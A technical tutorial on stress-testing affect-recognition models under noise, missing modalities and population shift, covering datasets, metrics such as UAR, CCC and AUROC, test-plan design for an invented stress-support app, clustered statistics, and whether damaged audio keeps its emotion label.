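# Stress-testing emotion-recognition models under noise, missing inputs and changes of population

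## What affect-recognition models take in, put out and are scored on

Affect recognition is the inference of a person's emotion, mood or stress from signals such as voice, face, words or skin conductance. It belongs to affective computing, a field that took shape in the 1990s. *The MSP-Podcast Corpus* (Busso, Lotfian and colleagues, 2025) lists mental health, security, education and entertainment among the possible uses of affect recognition. Researchers call each kind of input, such as audio, video or a wristband signal, a modality. A stress test evaluates a model under conditions deliberately made worse than, or different from, those in its training data.

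### From the sensor to the output

A six-second clip of someone talking to a laptop camera contains an audio waveform and perhaps 150 video frames. At 16,000 samples a second, the rate Busso and colleagues chose for their corpus of podcast speech, the waveform is 96,000 numbers. A speech recogniser may add a transcript, which counts as a separate modality. Because the audio and the transcript both come from the same microphone, a noisy room can damage both at once.

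A voice-activity detector then marks the stretches that contain speech, and a face detector crops the face out of each frame. Lian, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *MERBench*, used tools of this sort to build a set of Chinese film and television clips, and kept only clips in which most frames showed a single face and most of the faces belonged to one person. Nobody does that filtering in ordinary use, and when the detector finds no face, the later stages get no facial input.

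The next step turns sound, words and images into features, which are lists of numbers that summarise each signal. Older systems measure quantities such as pitch, energy and duration and compute statistics on them over the clip. Newer ones pass the waveform through a large network pretrained on unlabelled speech, commonly wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT or WavLM. They pass the transcript through a language model such as BERT, and the face through an image network. The part specific to emotion can be small. To predict emotion categories, Busso and colleagues added a two-layer head to speech networks of about 310 million parameters and fine-tuned the resulting models.

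Fusion combines the modalities. Lian and colleagues distinguish utterance-level fusion from sequence-level fusion. Utterance-level fusion summarizes each modality over the whole clip before combining them, which loses some detail. Sequence-level fusion keeps the order of events, so the model can relate a word to a facial movement. The model then outputs either a probability for each emotion or a number on a rating scale.

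A wristband model follows the same steps with slower signals. Schmidt, Reiss and colleagues (2018), in *Introducing WESAD, a Multimodal Dataset for Wearable Stress and Affect Detection*, recorded the pulse at the wrist 64 times a second and skin conductance four times a second. They detected heartbeats as peaks in the pulse signal and used them to calculate heart rate and its variability. They also split skin conductance into a slow baseline and brief responses, then gave the resulting features to standard classifiers. Most of these features came from 60-second windows, each starting a quarter of a second after the previous one. One second of bad skin contact therefore falls inside about 240 consecutive windows, so a short fault can spoil a minute of predictions.

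### Where the labels come from

A category label is a word such as anger or happiness. A dimensional label is a position on one or more scales, usually valence (negative to positive), arousal (calm to active) and dominance (weak to strong). In MSP-Podcast, at least five raters hear each clip. Each rater picks one main emotion out of eight, or writes in another, and scores the three dimensions from 1 to 7. The category label is the emotion with the most votes, and the label for each dimension is the average score.

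If five raters score valence at 2, 3, 3, 4 and 6, the model trains towards the mean of 3.6, a value none of them gave. Lian and colleagues discarded the highest and lowest ratings before averaging, which would change this target to 3.3. Category labels and dimensional ratings are not interchangeable, since cold anger and hot anger share a category but differ in arousal.

Raters agree only moderately. For the main emotion in MSP-Podcast, Busso and colleagues report a kappa of 0.41, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, and they consider this high for natural speech and eight classes. Even so, no category won the vote for 48,180 of the 267,905 clips, or 18%. For IEMOCAP, an older corpus of acted dialogue, *Training speech emotion classifier without categorical annotations* (2022) reports 25%. Researchers often drop such clips from the test. Lian and colleagues moved theirs to an unlabelled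 pool, and Derington, Wierstorf and colleagues (2023), in *Testing Correctness, Fairness, and Robustness of Speech Emotion Recognition Models*, removed them from one of their test corpora. A category score therefore tends to measure performance only on clips where listeners agreed, although a product also receives the other clips.

Raters cannot identify an emotion from a trace of skin conductance, so corpora of body signals need another source of labels. Schmidt and colleagues used the phase of a laboratory protocol. Participants gave a five-minute speech to a panel and then counted down from 2023 in steps of 17, and the researchers labelled everything recorded during those tasks as stress. They also collected questionnaires to validate the protocol, but their evaluation used the protocol labels, so a participant who enjoyed the speech would still count as stressed. The other source is self-report,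 which *When Wellness Stress Detection Enters Healthcare Workflows* (Kwon, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) uses for part of its data, recordings from hospital nurses who rated their own stress afterwards. It compares only the highest and lowest stress levels, leaving out the ambiguous middle one.

All of these labels are indirect measures of feeling. Raters judge how an expression comes across, a protocol label records what the experimenter did, and a self-report depends on memory and honesty. A tester who damages a recording also needs to check separately whether its label still holds.

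Eight corpora come up repeatedly in work on these models:

- **MSP-Podcast** contains 409 hours of natural English speech from podcasts, with both categories and dimensional ratings.
- **IEMOCAP** contains about 12 hours of scripted and improvised dialogue by ten actors, also with both label types.
- **MELD** contains about 13,000 utterances from the television series *Friends*, with emotion and sentiment labels.
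- **CMU-MOSI** contains 2,199 utterances from YouTube film reviews, with sentiment ratings from −3 to +3.
- **CMU-MOSEI** extends the same scale to about 66 hours of video and 1,000 speakers.
- **RAF-DB** contains about 30,000 face photographs from the internet, with expression categories from around 40 raters per image.
- **AffectNet** contains about a million face images from web searches, some 440,000 of them with hand-made labels for expression, and also covers valence and arousal.
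- **WESAD**, the dataset of Schmidt and colleagues, contains wrist and chest signals from 15 people during neutral, stressful and amusing phases.

In the scoping review *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools*, around 80% of the studies that reused an existing dataset used WESAD. Much of the published research on wearable stress detection is therefore based on data from only 15 people, twelve men and three women, with an average age of 27.5.

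### How the scores work

Emotion corpora usually contain a lot of neutral speech and little fear or disgust, so plain accuracy is misleading. Suppose a model sorts 100 clips as follows.

| True label | Predicted neutral | Predicted happy | Predicted angry | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (80 clips) | 78 | 1 | 1 | 0.975 |
| Happy (12 clips) | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Angry (8 clips) | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0.25 |

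The model is right on 83 clips, so its accuracy is 83%, but answering "neutral" every time would give 80%. Recall is the share of a class's clips that the model labels correctly, and unweighted average recall (UAR) is the mean of the per-class recalls. The model's UAR is (0.975 + 0.25 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.49, compared with 0.33 for always answering "neutral". With two classes, UAR is the same as balanced accuracy.

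Recall ignores false alarms. Precision, the share of a model's "angry" answers that are correct, covers them, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For anger in the table, precision is 2/3 and recall is 1/4, so F1 is 0.36. Macro-F1 is the average of the class F1 values, here 0.55. Micro-F1 pools all the clips first, and it equals accuracy, here 0.83, when each clip has exactly one label and one prediction. *EmoBed* (2019) describes F1 as the harmonic mean of unweighted precision and recall, which gives 0.59 for the same table if precision and recall are each averaged over classes before being combined. A results table that reports "F1" without naming the variant is therefore hard to interpret.

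On the first MSP-Podcast test set, which has 12,457 neutral clips and 348 fearful ones, the WavLM model of Busso and colleagues reached a micro-F1 of 0.394 but a macro-F1 of only 0.297. On the third test set, which has 400 clips of each emotion, the two scores were closer, at 0.373 and 0.356.

Dimensional ratings need a different score. Pearson correlation, written r, measures whether predictions rise and fall with the labels, and ignores whether they sit at the right level. The concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) adds that requirement. With mean m and standard deviation s for the predictions, and M and S for the labels:

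CCC = 2 × r × s × S / (s² + S² + (m − M)²)

The concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) runs from −1 to +1. Suppose the true valence ratings of five clips are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with variance 2, and a model predicts 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The correlation is 1, but the CCC is 4 / (2 + 2 + 1) = 0.8. If the constant offset grows from one point to two, the CCC falls to 4 / (2 + 2 + 4) = 0.5 while the correlation stays at 1. Errors of scale also lower the CCC. Predictions of 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4 have the right mean and perfect correlation but half the spread, and their CCC is also 0.8.

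Pandit and Schuller (2019) prove in *The Many-to-Many Mapping Between the Concordance Correlation Coefficient and the Mean Square* that a lower mean squared error does not guarantee a higher CCC. On the five clips, for example, a model that predicts 3 every time has a mean squared error of 2 and a CCC of zero, whereas the model with the two-point offset has a mean squared error of 4 and a CCC of 0.5.

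When predictions and labels have the same spread, S, and correlate perfectly, the formula reduces to 1 / (1 + d²/2S²), where d is the offset between them. An offset of a third of a standard deviation therefore lowers CCC by only about 0.05. Derington and colleagues saw this with a WavLM model whose arousal predictions had shifted downwards. The shift barely lowered its CCC but showed up in other tests, such as the one that compares the distribution of predictions with that of the labels. The same offset lowers CCC more where people's ratings vary little, so CCC values from different test sets are not strictly comparable. The WavLM model of Busso and colleagues scored 0.72 for valence on their first test set and 0.55 on their second, which they had assembled without searching for emotional speech. The second set is mostly neutral or unclear and its raters agree much less, so some of the drop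 probably reflects the labels rather than the model.

For yes-or-no problems such as stress detection, the usual score is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, and 0.5 is chance. AUROC depends only on ranking, so it doesn't require a cut-off. This makes it useful for comparing models but less useful for predicting how a product will perform, because a product needs a cut-off. In *Detection and Classification of Physiological Activation States Through Biosignal Analysis*, two of the fifteen participants had almost the same accuracy, 0.685 and 0.688, but AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.78. The cut-off misclassified 43% of the negative cases for the participant with the higher AUROC.

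AUROC is also less misleading than accuracy when one class is much more common than the other. In the nurse recordings of Kwon and colleagues, about 80% of the cases are stress. A detector that always output "stress" would be about 80% accurate, but its AUROC would be 0.5.

### Noise, missing inputs and distribution shift

Noise degrades inputs without removing them. Testers simulate it with corruptions, which damage the input in a defined, repeatable way at a stated severity. For sound, the severity is usually given as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the power of the wanted signal divided by that of the noise, expressed in decibels. At 10 dB, the speech has ten times the power of the noise. Derington and colleagues added a single cough to each clip at 10 dB and found that predictions moved towards happiness, presumably because the models confused coughing with laughter.

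When an input is missing, a whole modality is absent, though the others may be perfect. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MissMAC-Bench*, name sensor failure and environmental interference as causes. If someone covers the laptop camera, for example, the model has only voice and words to work from. The boundary between noisy and missing inputs is not sharp, because a frame too dark for the face detector to find a face is effectively missing.

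Distribution shift occurs when the people, devices or settings differ from those in the training data, or when some states are more or less common, even if the inputs are undamaged. Kwon and colleagues trained stress detectors on two corpora at a time and tested them on a third, all recorded with the same model of wristband. The AUROC was about 0.90 when WESAD was the test corpus, but between 0.52 and 0.57 for the other two, a laboratory study with milder stressors and the nurse recordings. They traced part of the difficulty to movement, which accompanies stress under one protocol and its absence under another. They also warn that, because the nurses' labels are sparse and retrospective, the poor result on that corpus cannot be attributed to physiology alone.

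A good score on clean data is weak evidence that a model will cope with noise, missing inputs or a new population, partly because of how researchers assemble the data. Busso and colleagues rejected every segment with an estimated signal-to-noise ratio below 15 dB, along with segments that were mostly music or had more than one speaker. Scores on test clips that passed those filters are almost no evidence of how a model would perform in a noisy kitchen. The clips also have intact audio and come from the same kind of source as the training data.

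The other reason is that models can reach the same score using different cues. Derington and colleagues synthesised neutrally spoken English sentences with positive or negative wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, the wording shifted one WavLM model's valence predictions by about 0.12 in the matching direction, but shifted those of a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on multilingual parliamentary speech by only 0.02. A model that relies more on wording should do worse when noise masks the words or the speakers change language, and its score on clean speech doesn't reveal this.

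In the same experiments, three of the eleven models tied at 0.51 on clean data, a score that averages CCC for the three dimensions and UAR for categories. They passed 43%, 45% and 66% of the robustness tests. The researchers chose the pass marks as illustrations, and different ones would change these percentages. The two models with the lowest clean score, 0.38, were also the least robust, so the clean score can weed out poor candidates, but it could not have separated the three that tied.

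## Writing the test plan

Before seeing any results, testers write a test plan that lists the conditions under which they will run a model, with a score and a pass condition for each. The plan starts from the intended use, which determines what will go wrong with the signals and how serious each kind of error is. For example, an invented stress-support app uses data from a wristband, a phone microphone and a phone camera to decide every ten minutes whether the wearer is stressed, and offers a breathing exercise if so.

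### From the use to a table of conditions

The app makes 84 decisions in fourteen hours of wear. Suppose the wearer is stressed at eight of them. If the app misses one, the wearer is no worse off than without the app. A needless offer interrupts the wearer, who will turn the app off after many of them. Suppose pilot users put up with two a day. Two out of 76 unstressed decisions is a false-alarm rate of 2.6%, so the developers have to set the cut-off to stay under that rate. A rate of 10% would mean seven or eight needless offers a day.

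That gives two metrics, recall for stress and needless offers per day, both measured at the cut-off the product will ship with. The developers then list the ways daily life can disrupt each signal. They use pilot logs to find how often each problem occurs, such as the strap losing contact with the skin. The table might look like this, with invented numbers.

| Condition | Share of wearing time | Severity levels | Metric | Pass condition |
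|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged signals | 20% | None | Recall; needless offers per day | Recall at least 0.50; at most 2 offers |
| Loose wristband | 25% | Contact lost for 10%, 30% or 60% of each window | Change in recall; needless offers | Recall falls by at most 0.05 at 10% and 30%; at most 2 offers at every level |
| Other people talking | 30% | SNR of 20, 10 or 0 dB | Change in recall; needless offers | Recall falls by at most 0.05 at 20 and 10 dB; at most 2 offers at every level |
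| Dim room | 10% | Brightness cut to 50%, 25% or 10% | Change in recall; needless offers | Recall falls by at most 0.05 at 50% and 25%; at most 2 offers at every level |
| Phone in a pocket | 50% | Muffled sound, no image | Recall; needless offers | Recall no lower than a wristband-only model; at most 2 offers |
| Walking outdoors | 10% | Movement, wind and shaky video together: mild, moderate, severe | Needless offers | At most 2 offers at every level |
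| New wearer | First week of every wearer | People absent from training | Needless offers per person | At most 2 offers for nine people in ten |

The shares overlap because someone can wear a loose strap in a noisy room. At the worst levels in the table, recall can fall very low but needless offers are still limited, since an app that stops making offers in a loud bar does little harm.

Testers often want one number per condition. *OpenVNA* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an open-source toolkit for damaging video recordings, uses the area under the curve of accuracy against severity, approximated from ten evenly spaced levels. This weights every level equally, although some levels occur more often than others in real use. If the app's recall under background talk is 0.50 at 20 dB, 0.44 at 10 dB and 0.20 at 0 dB, the plain average is 0.38. If 70% of the noisy time is at the mildest level,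 25% at the middle one and 5% at the worst, the weighted average is 0.47. The results should also include recall at each level, because neither average shows the sharp drop at 0 dB.

A score that measures only the drop in performance can make a bad model look good. *AVROBUSTBENCH* (Maharana, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2025) tested models that recognise events from sound and video. One of its measures divides the drop in percentage points by 100 and subtracts the result from 1. On damaged clips from AudioSet, a large collection of labelled YouTube clips, Wav2CLIP got the best value of the five models, 0.98. Its mean average precision, a ranking score, fell by only 1.4 points, from 3.1 to 1.7. CAV-MAE got the worst value, 0.82, although its mean average precision on the damaged clips was still 32.0. To avoid this problem, the app's table first requires a recall of 0.50 on undamaged signals.

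### Damaging the raw signal or the features

Testers can add noise to the waveform or darken the video frames and rerun the whole pipeline, or they can add random numbers to the stored features or set some of them to zero. The second method takes much less computation and works even when a corpus supplies only features.

Random noise added to the features is a weak proxy for real noise because the steps that turn sensor data into features introduce their own errors. In the app's wristband, movement adds false peaks to the pulse waveform, the peak detector counts them, and the model receives a raised heart rate that looks like stress. Random noise added to the heart rate would push it down as often as up. When people talk in the background, the speech recogniser may produce fluent but wrong words, and the text features then describe a different sentence. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR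 Transcripts* (2024) cites two earlier experiments in which about 30% of words were wrong. Emotion accuracy fell by less than 3% on one corpus and by nearly 10% on IEMOCAP, so the effect is hard to predict without running the recogniser.

Feature noise also has no physical scale. In *Reliability-aware Cross-sample Enhancement for Robust Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026), an existing model, C-MIB, makes 85.65% of the positive-or-negative judgements on CMU-MOSI correctly when the features have Gaussian noise of intensity 1.0. We can't predict from this result how the model would perform in a kitchen with the tap running. Damaging the features more doesn't always make the task harder, either. In *MoLAN* (2025), accuracy rose as the researchers masked a larger share of the audio and visual features, which they attribute to noise already present in those features.

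Lee and Cho (2026), in *Multimodal emotion recognition in the wild*, make the same criticism, calling feature-level damage a "simplified proxy". They damaged the raw inputs of CMU-MOSI and CMU-MOSEI instead, and existing models got significantly worse, with damage to the language input having the largest effect. Their code, published as *MER in the Wild* by y00nsun, mixes speech, music, environmental or white noise into the audio at a chosen SNR, and blurs the face or pastes hands, objects or textures over it. It then runs the face detector and extracts the features, so a hand over the mouth can also make the detector fail.

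Yuan and colleagues tested the same models under both kinds of damage, using SIMS v2, a Chinese sentiment corpus. They reported accuracy summarised over a range of severities. In the table, the number before each arrow is for a model trained on clean data, and the number after it is for the same model when its training also included randomly dropped features.

| Model | Random feature drop | White noise in the audio | Blur in the video |
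|---|---|---|---|
| CTFN | 62.4 → 66.5 | 63.1 → 63.3 | 76.9 → 77.1 |
| TPFN | 64.1 → 66.9 | 62.0 → 63.4 | 76.9 → 76.3 |
| T2FN | 65.0 → 65.7 | 62.6 → 63.0 | 77.6 → 76.3 |
| MMIN | 63.3 → 66.8 | 60.3 → 62.6 | 76.5 → 76.3 |
| GCNet | 63.8 → 66.3 | 59.1 → 62.1 | 76.4 → 76.3 |

Among the models trained on clean data, CTFN is last under feature drop and first under white noise, so a team that chose a model by the feature test would have rejected the best one for noisy audio. Training on dropped features helped all five models against dropped features and white noise, but only one against blur. The gaps are small, often a point or two, and the results don't include the variation between training runs, so the exact order may not hold. The results still show that a feature test can't replace a test on raw inputs. The feature test remains useful for debugging the fusion step on its own.

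Recordings from real use contain the kinds of noise the model will face, but in unknown mixtures. Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024) argue in *Speech Robust Bench*, which presents a set of 114 perturbations for testing speech recognisers, that such data can show average performance without showing which kind of noise causes the errors. The app's team needs controlled perturbations to find the model's weak point, and a smaller set of real recordings to check that those perturbations resemble conditions in real use.

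Toolkits save much of the work for sound and video. OpenVNA covers eight categories of damage to raw data, including reverberation, background noise, occlusion and speech-recognition errors, and lets the tester set the start, end and strength of each. Speech Robust Bench includes real environmental noise at 10 to 40 dB, so it would not cover the 0 dB level in the app's table. None of these tools damages pulse or skin-conductance signals, so the team would have to write those corruptions itself.

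### Single damages first, then the ones that occur together

Three signals, each intact or damaged at one of three levels, give 64 combinations. Damaging one signal at a time takes only nine runs and shows which signal the model depends on. *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence* (2026) uses this design on medical data, with three severities. It also separates corrupted inputs from missing ones, which contribute nothing, because corrupted inputs can mislead the model. The app's table likewise separates a dim image from no image.

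The plan also needs tests that damage both signals at once, because an intact signal can compensate for a damaged one. Maharana and colleagues tested CAV-MAE on VGGSound, a corpus of video clips labelled by sound, where its accuracy on clean data was 65.5%. Severe damage to the video alone lowered accuracy by 9.5 points, and damage to the audio alone lowered it by 15.0. Damaging both lowered it by 29.9 points, more than the 24.5 obtained by adding the separate losses. On Kinetics-Sounds, a set of action videos, the separate losses were 12.6 and 7.1 points, and the combined loss was 30.0. These tests measured event recognition, and the size of the effect may differ in emotion models, but adding up single-signal losses is likely to underestimate the combined loss.

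The plan needs to combine only problems that share a cause. Maharana and colleagues paired audio and video noise this way. For wind, they added gusts to the soundtrack and motion blur to the picture, and for a concert, they added loud music and changing brightness. In the app's table, walking outdoors moves the wristband, puts wind in the microphone and shakes the camera at once. A dim room and a loose strap have no common cause, so that pair can wait unless it appears often in the pilot logs.

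### The same damage for every model, and none of it in training

If two models are tested with different random noise, part of the difference in their scores is due to chance. The team should generate the damaged test set once, store it, and run every model on the same files. For the wristband, it should store the masks, which record the seconds when the wristband loses contact, and the random seed that produced them. Repeating the test with a few other seeds shows whether the result depends on where the gaps fall.

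Every candidate model should go through the full plan, including those that lost on clean data. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) tested action-recognition methods with wind noise and defocused video and found that these corruptions changed the methods' ranking.

Training on noise is good practice, but a test with the same noise then measures how well the model learned that noise. In OpenVNA, CTFN trained with dropped features gained 4.2 points on that kind of damage, but only 0.2 to 0.3 on white noise and blur. *Scalable Frameworks for Real-World Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* (2025) trains with objects over the mouth, Gaussian noise and blur, and tests with hands over the mouth and pixelated faces. The app's developers could train with music and traffic and keep office chatter for the test. They should at least use different noise recordings for training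 and testing, as a model can learn a particular recording.

The people in the data need to be separated in the same way. *How Much Prosody Does Your ASR Encoder Already Know* (2026) divides its speech data by speaker, with about half for fitting, a quarter for choosing features and operating points, and a quarter for the reported results. The app's developers choose the cut-off on the middle group. If they adjust it on the test group until needless offers fall below two a day, they can no longer use that group to check whether the number will stay that low.

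### Where pass conditions come from

The limit of two needless offers is based on harm in use. This is the easiest kind of condition to defend because someone can check it by asking users. When a team can't trace a number back to harm, it needs another reference point.

Human performance is one basis for a threshold. Derington and colleagues suggest picking one rater at random for each clip, scoring that rater's answers as if they came from a model, and using the result as the threshold. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) applies a similar idea to an AI model that rates recorded conversations with voice assistants. It compares the model's agreement with human raters to the raters' agreement with each other, using the same resampling for both. The 95% intervals overlapped on seven of eight qualities. The exception was audio clarity, where the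 interval for the correlation was 0.34 to 0.58 between humans and 0.00 to 0.30 between the model and humans. Overlap is a lenient test, because a model passes more easily in a smaller study, where the intervals are wider. For the app, human raters can set a standard only for voice and face.

The lowest baseline is an app that makes offers at random. At the permitted false-alarm rate of 2.6%, it would catch 2.6% of stressed moments, so a recall of 0.50 is well above chance. A simple rule, such as making an offer when heart rate is high and the wearer is sitting still, is a harder baseline. If the model can't beat it, the microphone and camera aren't justified. For the pocket condition in the table, the baseline is a wristband-only model. If recall falls below that model's, the bad sound is making the predictions worse and the app should ignore it.

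The last reference is the variation between training runs. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the data, and a number called the seed fixes most of them. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned one speech recogniser six times, changing only the seed. Word error rates differed by 0.04 points on held-out speech similar to the training data. On Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings, they differed by 8.57 points, and the run that did best on the held-out speech did worst. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found the same pattern in image, language and medical models, so emotion models probably show it too.

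If σ is the standard deviation between seeds, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, and 95% of such differences lie within 1.96 × √2 × σ = 2.77σ of zero. With a σ of 0.02 in recall, two designs trained once each must differ by more than 0.055 before the team can distinguish the difference from seed variation. Ginjala and colleagues warn that a σ from six runs is only a rough estimate. Derington and colleagues fine-tuned their transformer models with a single seed each, so small differences in their rankings deserve caution. Seed variation matters when choosing between designs, but it doesn't make the score of the one trained model that ships in the app less certain. If the developers retrain that model, even on the same data, they need to run the stress tests again.

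Thresholds should be written in advance because someone has to decide whether to release the app, and without them it is easy to find a reason why the observed drop is fine. The usual objection is that they are arbitrary, since nothing makes a fall of 0.05 in recall acceptable and a fall of 0.06 unacceptable. Derington and colleagues largely concede this, noting that a small change in a threshold can turn a pass into a fail, and recommend looking only at the raw results when an application sets no requirement. A plan should therefore report the raw results beside every verdict, so that readers can apply their own thresholds. For the less well-founded numbers, the team can also show which verdicts would change at 0.03 or 0.08.

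The more thresholds the plan sets, the more likely a sound model is to miss one by chance. The app's table contains 23 checks. If a sound model had a 5% chance of failing each one, and the checks were independent, it would fail at least one 69% of the time. The plan should therefore name the few checks that decide the release. Ginjala and colleagues similarly fixed their main measure before they saw any results.

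### How many people, and how sure

Suppose five people have recalls of 0.90, 0.82, 0.75, 0.68 and 0.60 on clean signals and 0.85, 0.78, 0.68, 0.63 and 0.56 with background talk. The mean falls from 0.75 to 0.70. If the tester treats the two lists as separate groups, the standard error of the difference is 0.074 and the drop looks like noise. But everyone got worse, by between 0.04 and 0.07. With a paired comparison the tester takes each person's difference first:

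standard error = standard deviation of the differences / √(number of people)

Here this is 0.012 / √5 = 0.005, and the drop is clear. The same method works for comparing two models on the same people and is the main statistical reason to give every model identical files.

Recall over a whole test set, AUROC and CCC have no simple formula of this kind once each person contributes many windows. The usual answer is the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by redrawing the test data many times. The important choice is to redraw whole people. For 15 people it goes like this:

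1. Draw 15 people at random with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Take all of each drawn person's windows, both clean and damaged.
3. Compute the score on each version and subtract.
4. Repeat at least 1,000 times.
5. Report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences as a 95% interval.

*OpenMHC* (2026), a benchmark for wearable data, uses 1,000 of these paired draws and keeps each participant's days together. *Separating Voice from Age in COPD Screening* (2026), a study of lung disease with 67 participants, uses 20,000. It warns that redrawing single recordings would treat repeated measurements of one person as independent and make the interval too narrow. In *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap* (2019), redrawing speech in correlated blocks, rather than ignoring the correlation, made intervals about 1.5 times as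 wide on one dataset and twice as wide on another. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which covers language-model tests whose questions come in related groups, standard errors corrected for the grouping could be more than three times as large as the uncorrected ones.

A team can estimate the problem before collecting any data. With n people and m windows each, the effective sample size is

n × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

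The divisor is the design effect, which statisticians use to plan trials that recruit whole clinics or classes. *Statistical Considerations for the Design and Analysis of Pragmatic Trials* defines ρ as the variance between groups divided by the total variance, which here is the share of variation that comes from differences between people. At 84 decisions a day, a week's pilot with 15 people gives about 600 windows per person, or 9,000 in total. If ρ is 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 599 × 0.1 = 60.9, and the 9,000 windows carry about as much information as 148 independent ones. A standard error that treats all the windows as independent would be too small by a factor of √60.9, or nearly eight.

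The effective number can't exceed n/ρ, which is 150 here, however long the recordings are, so a second week with the same 15 people would add almost nothing. A ρ of 0.01 would give about 1,290 effective windows, and a ρ of 0.2 about 75. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most values in practice fall between 0 and 0.20 but that the range is very wide, so the app's team should estimate its own from the pilot. The formula also assumes that any two windows from one person are equally correlated, which is far from true when windows overlap. At the quarter-second steps that Schmidt and colleagues used for most WESAD features, 600 windows would cover only three and a half minutes.

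Recall uses only stressed windows. Eight a day for a week gives 56 per person. With ρ at 0.1, these are equivalent to 56 / 6.5 = 8.6 independent windows per person, or 129 for 15 people. A recall of 0.50 would then have a 95% interval of about ±0.09. Narrowing it to ±0.04 takes about 70 people. Estimating the paired drop in recall may take fewer if the damage affects everyone similarly. Bootstrap intervals also tend to be too narrow with only 15 people.

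The pass condition should use the interval for the change in recall. If the model passes whenever the drop is "not significant", a small test is easier to pass, because with few people almost no drop is significant. For the limit of 0.05, the model passes if the whole interval lies above −0.05 and fails if the whole interval lies below it. An interval of −0.09 to +0.01 includes −0.05, so the result is inconclusive and the team needs to recruit more people.

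## Checking that a damaged recording still carries the labelled emotion

A corruption test normally scores a model's output on the damaged recording against the original recording's label. This works for speech recognition because adding rain noise doesn't change which words someone spoke. But most emotion labels record how raters perceived a clip, and damage can change that. If a tester slows an angry sentence until it sounds sad, the test marks the output "sad" as an error, even though new listeners would also label the clip sad.

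### Noises that listeners ignore and edits that they hear

Jaiswal and Mower Provost (2021), in *Best Practices for Noise-Based Augmentation to Improve the Performance of Emotion Recognition*, checked whether damaged IEMOCAP recordings still carry the labelled emotion. They picked 900 clips, 100 for each combination of low, medium and high arousal and valence, and made ten damaged versions of each. Four versions had background sounds, such as rain, coughing or a creaking door, at the start or throughout the clip at 20, 10 or 0 dB. The other six had changes such as echo, a different speed or pitch, missing words, or an added laugh or sob.

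Three crowdsourced workers compared each damaged clip with its original and judged whether arousal and valence were the same, and the majority view counted. Workers who heard a difference also rated the damaged clip from 1 to 5 for both. The fullest results are in Jaiswal's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Implicit Design Choices and Their Impact on Emotion Recognition Model Development*.

| Change to the clip | Clips judged different |
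|---|---|
| Words or letters dropped, or a short stretch sped up | 1% |
| Echo, or volume fading in or out | 4% |
| Background sounds | 5% at most |
| "Uh" or "umm" inserted | 6%, or 10% with long pauses |
| Whole clip at 1.25 times the speed | 13% |
| Laugh added | 17% |
| Sob added | 22% |
| Pitch raised | 22% |
| Whole clip at 0.75 times the speed | 28% |
| Pitch lowered | 29% |

Each percentage is for arousal or valence, whichever changed more often. The paper and the thesis differ on whether the speed and pitch edits affected arousal or valence.

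Background sounds, echo, fading and small cuts are perception-preserving, meaning that listeners usually still hear the same emotion. Fillers, laughs, sobs and changes of pitch or overall speed are perception-changing. Even the worst edit didn't change the emotion listeners heard in most clips, but testers can't tell which clips changed without re-rating them. Listeners ignored coughs and sneezes, so the models were probably wrong when their predictions moved towards happiness after Derington and colleagues added a cough.

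Jaiswal and Mower Provost advise against changing the speed of a whole clip by more than 5% and against adding pauses, sobs or laughter. They tested only speed changes of 25%, so the 5% limit is a judgement they did not test.

Their result for background noise is probably too favourable, because the workers could compare each noisy clip with the clean one. Parada-Cabaleiro, Batliner and colleagues (2023), in *Perception and classification of emotions in nonsense speech*, tested 132 Italian students without a clean clip for comparison. The students heard recordings of French actors speaking a meaningless sentence in six emotions, and chose from ten options. At −1 dB, bells, rain or station noise lowered their UAR from 38% to between 25% and 28%. Recall for hot anger fell from 44% to below 20%, while recall for sadness stayed above 60%, because noise made the other emotions sound subdued and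 listeners mistook them for sadness. The noise level hardly explains the difference from the IEMOCAP result, since −1 dB is almost the same as 0 dB. The lack of a clean clip probably explains more, though the nonsense speech also gave listeners no wording to rely on.

Listeners recognise some emotions in noise better than others. In *Exploring the impact of noise, language familiarity, and experimental settings*, Amorese, Cuciniello and colleagues (2025) played Italian sentences over the babble of eight other voices to Dutch students who spoke no Italian. At −5 dB, the students recognised an average of 5.9 of 8 angry clips, compared with 7.5 without noise. For fear, the average fell from 4.9 to 1.5, about what they would get by guessing among the five emotions. A label check therefore needs separate results for each emotion, because a noise condition may otherwise pass when listeners recognise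 its angry clips but not its fearful ones.

### How the choice of damage changes the verdict on a model

Jaiswal trained a conventional speech network on clean clips, on clips with different types of noise from those in the test, and on clips with the same types. The table gives its UAR for arousal and then valence, each sorted into low, medium and high, so chance is 0.33. On undamaged clips it scored 0.67 for arousal and 0.59 for valence.

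| Training data | Tested on all damage | Tested on perception-preserving damage only |
|---|---|---|
| Clean clips | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.50, 0.42 |
| Other types of noise | 0.55, 0.42 | 0.57, 0.48 |
| Same types of noise | 0.66, 0.59 | 0.60, 0.52 |

With all damage included, the clean-trained network looks close to useless, and training on the same noise appears to recover almost all the lost performance. On the damage that leaves the labels trustworthy, the clean-trained network does better, and noise training recovers only part of the loss. A team relying on the "all damage" column would overestimate both the harm from damage and the benefit of noise training. Jaiswal suggests that the noise-trained network learned to recognise and undo the edits that change perception, so it would give the original label even where a listener would now hear a different emotion.

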